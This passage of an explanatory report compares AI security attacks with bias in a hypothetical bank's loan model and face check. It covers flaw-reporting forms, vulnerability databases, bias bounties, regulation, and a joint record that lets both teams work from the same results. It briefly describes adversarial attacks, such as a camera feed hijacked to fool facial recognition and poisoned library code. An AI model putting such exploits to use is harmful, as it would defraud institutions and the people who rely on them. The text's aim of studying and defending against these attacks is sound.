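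| Problem | Has it caused harm? | Could someone exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight on $z$ | Yes, the bank refused creditworthy people | Yes, by borrowing a phone |
| Missing repayment records for group B | Yes | Not by changing an application |
| Altered selfie that worked only in a test | No | Yes |

A person who answers "no" to the second question skips the questions about attackers. Longpre and colleagues also ask about child sexual abuse material and direct reports of it elsewhere, because even sending evidence of it can be a crime.

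A survey of 12 existing reporting systems shows why FLARE-AI was designed as a common form. The systems had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for a model's name but not for details such as its version or how and where the person used it, although developers said they needed these. FLARE-AI requires 6 fields, offers up to 30, and can send the same machine-readable report to several companies and databases.

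At publication, FLARE-AI was available as a demonstration, and several organisations had committed to receiving its reports. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also doesn't produce the filings that regulators require, and it doesn't yet handle flaws that spread from one model to another through shared data or retraining. The bank could use the two sorting questions without adopting the system.

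### What a common assessment can get wrong

A joint record needs a clear definition of what belongs in it. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen (2024) found no agreed definition. Entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) at the time included ChatGPT failing to follow instructions about which words to use, and a faked video of Ukraine's president made by AI that had worked as intended. One entry contained only placeholder text.

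Tuovinen and Halunen then searched six databases in November 2023 for cases that met four criteria. Each case had to be a reliably reported real event, involve somebody deliberately exploiting a weakness, cause demonstrable harm, and depend on a weakness in the AI component itself. Only six cases met all four. Another 27 met three criteria fully and one partially, and the databases gave too little detail on eight more.

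One of the six is directly relevant to the bank's face check. Fraudsters hijacked a camera feed to get past facial recognition in a Chinese tax system and obtained $77 million through fake invoices. In another, attackers hid malicious code in a component of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. That case is a questionable fit because it looks like the kind of ordinary software attack that the fourth criterion should exclude.

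None of the six cases concerned unequal decisions about groups of people. The second criterion rules out most such cases, because bias usually occurs without an intruder. If the bank adopted these criteria for its joint record, it would leave out the missing repayment records and most of its own approval gap.

The small number of cases found is weak evidence of how often attacks occur. Tuovinen and Halunen concluded that the problem was small at the time, but they expected to have missed some cases, and their search is now three years old. Companies have little incentive to publish successful attacks. The problem of definition also remains, as Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) still call for clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*.

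#### Examples are not rates

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before real attackers do, produces examples of failure, whereas bias is a difference between rates. Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts with altered selfies in group B and 100 in group A, and 12 succeed in group B and 4 in group A. The success rate is 4% in both groups, but the counts alone would make group B look three times as vulnerable.

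One working attack may be enough to justify a security repair, but one wrongful refusal is almost no evidence of a gap between groups. The number of bounty reports is also a poor measure of bias, because it depends on who takes part and what they choose to look for. The bank can still use the two methods in sequence, with red teamers finding an attack and auditors then trying it on equally large random samples from each group.

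#### Who takes part

The people best placed to recognise unfair treatment may not be security researchers. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which campaigns against harmful AI, studied the use of bounties to find such treatment in its report *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* Its researchers warn against building a community that prizes technical skill and excludes community advocates. They also call for fair pay, since many bounty programmes offer uncertain pay or none.

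Twitter's contest gives some support to this concern. During a discussion of the rules, people asked about caste bias, which The Verge suggests software developers in California might not notice. Both specialists and people without expertise in machine learning submitted successful entries. But everyone had to register on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, and Tech Brew reported that doubts remained about whether members of affected communities would take part.

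Bounties can also keep bias secret. According to AJL, companies that run them can typically prevent participants from publishing what they find, and the platforms depend on those companies for income. Keeping an attack secret until the bank has fixed the weakness protects customers, but refused applicants who never learn that a loan model is biased don't know they have grounds to complain.

#### When there is nothing to patch

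Bogdan Kulynych, who won Twitter's contest, told The Next Web (2021) that some harmful systems work exactly as their owners intended. An algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people on a site, for example, has no bug that the company wants to fix. He also warned against treating every ethical concern about algorithms as bias. Still, he thought bounties were useful because they can expose a possible harm before anyone has rigorous proof.

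The best remedy may then be to stop using the model. Twitter decided to let people choose how to crop their own pictures, and had begun to show many pictures uncropped before the contest started. A security process usually aims to repair a system or limit the damage. Limiting the damage may be reasonable for the bank's face check, where staff can review suspicious logins, but monitoring a discriminatory loan model does nothing for the people it has already refused. Musser and colleagues therefore say that organisations should consider whether using an AI system at all harms under-represented groups.

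A security team may also treat people as attackers even if they have a good reason to fool a model. Tuovinen and Halunen give the example of people protecting their privacy from mass surveillance. Similarly, the border that prevented Twitter's model from cropping a picture could serve an attacker or a user who wanted to post the whole picture. A joint record should therefore describe who benefits from a manipulation and who loses.

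### How governments divide the work

Public bodies mostly treat the two failures separately. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and would not focus on bias. A British bank could learn about attacks from the institute's research but would have to look elsewhere for guidance on discrimination in lending.

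In the United States, NIST publishes its taxonomy of attacks and its guidance on bias as separate documents. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023 covers both attacks and bias, and lists security and fairness among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. This resembles the arrangement the CSET workshop favoured, in which specialists use their own methods within one risk management process.

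The EU's AI Act also puts the main duties on bias and security in different articles. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. According to Zurkus, compliance guidance from June 2026 describes this as a continuing duty instead of a single audit. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. The articles partly overlap, because Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs could feed back into later inputs.

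The Act counts credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not a biometric check whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Both articles therefore cover the bank's loan model if it operates in the EU, but would not normally cover its face check. A bank that assessed only what these articles require could miss the false match gap.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin for credit scoring on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A bank should check which date applies before planning its assessments.

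US federal law has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules based on it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Lenders still have reasons to measure their approval gaps. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims, and some states have their own laws. Intentional discrimination also remains illegal.

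The law on security is different. Musser and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data, and might also act against companies whose AI is vulnerable, though its authority to do so is uncertain. The main federal law against hacking often depends on unauthorised access, which many attacks on models don't need. One finding about $z$ could raise unrelated legal questions, and the bank shouldn't assume that passing one kind of review means it would pass the other.

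### A joint record for the bank

The bank can keep its two specialist teams and still give them one record. A third group, such as the staff who already review its models independently, could run both sets of tests on the same version and enter the results. The common part of the record for $z$ might look like this:

| Common field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System, version and cutoff | Loan model, version 4, approves scores above 0 |
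| Suspected part | $z$, from purchased software; supplier and version noted |
| Test data | 1,000 protected applications from each group |
| Has it caused harm? | Yes, to creditworthy applicants in group B |
| Could someone exploit it? | Yes, by borrowing a phone |
| Original model | 124 flippable refusals, approval gap of 15 points |
| Original model with $z$ neutralised | 10 flippable refusals, gap of 9 points |
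| Retrained without $z$ | 12 flippable refusals, gap of 14 points |
| Next step | Find which input gained weight after retraining |

If each team had kept its own record, they might have tested different versions or used different applications, and nobody could have compared the results.

Other fields have to stay separate because the two teams need different answers:

| Question | Entry for attacks | Entry for bias |
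|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | A cheap change wins approval without improving the applicant's ability to repay | Groups have different approval rates, overall or among people who would repay |
| What evidence opens a case? | One change that works | A gap larger than its margin of error, or a complaint that needs a wider test |
| What background is needed? | A threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do | The groups compared, and where the labels and records came from |
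| How serious is it? | Likely losses, and how easily others could repeat the attack | How many people the bank wrongly refused, and what it cost them |
| Who needs to know? | The security team and the supplier, with details restricted until the repair | The fair-lending team, regulators where the law requires it, and the people affected |
| What else could the bank do? | Verify the phone's owner, or limit attempts | Reconsider past refusals, or stop using the model |
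| Who can close the case? | The head of security | The head of fair lending |

The bank should keep the two severity ratings separate rather than combine them into one score. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10, and a repair lowers the rating for attacks from 8 to 2 but raises the rating for bias from 3 to 7. The average falls from 5.5 to 4.5, even though the model now treats one group much worse. With separate ratings, the head of fair lending can keep the case open.

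If the bank accepts such a trade-off anyway, the record should name who made the decision and explain why. Many participants in the CSET workshop wanted organisations to disclose trade-offs between security, performance and fairness in high-risk systems, so that people could challenge harmful or discriminatory decisions. They did not want organisations to publish every vulnerability. The bank could tell applicants that it uses phone data and has accepted a wider approval gap to reduce fraud, without revealing which phone would raise their score.

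Lawyers should review the bias entries before the bank shares them. In the Workday case, the court treated the company's bias tests as legally privileged, and a bank that circulates similar results widely may lose that protection. The bank can limit this risk by keeping legal advice in a separate file. Both teams still need access to the measurements, or they will again judge the next repair differently.

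Customers also need a way to add to the record. Someone who fails a selfie check or is refused a loan can't tell whether the cause is an attack, a biased model or a correct decision. The complaint form should therefore ask what happened, when and through which app or branch, but not why. It should also let customers remain anonymous if they only want to report a pattern. Staff can then add the model's version and answer the two sorting questions. A single complaint may prove nothing, but after twenty similar ones from group B, the assessor would know where to test next.
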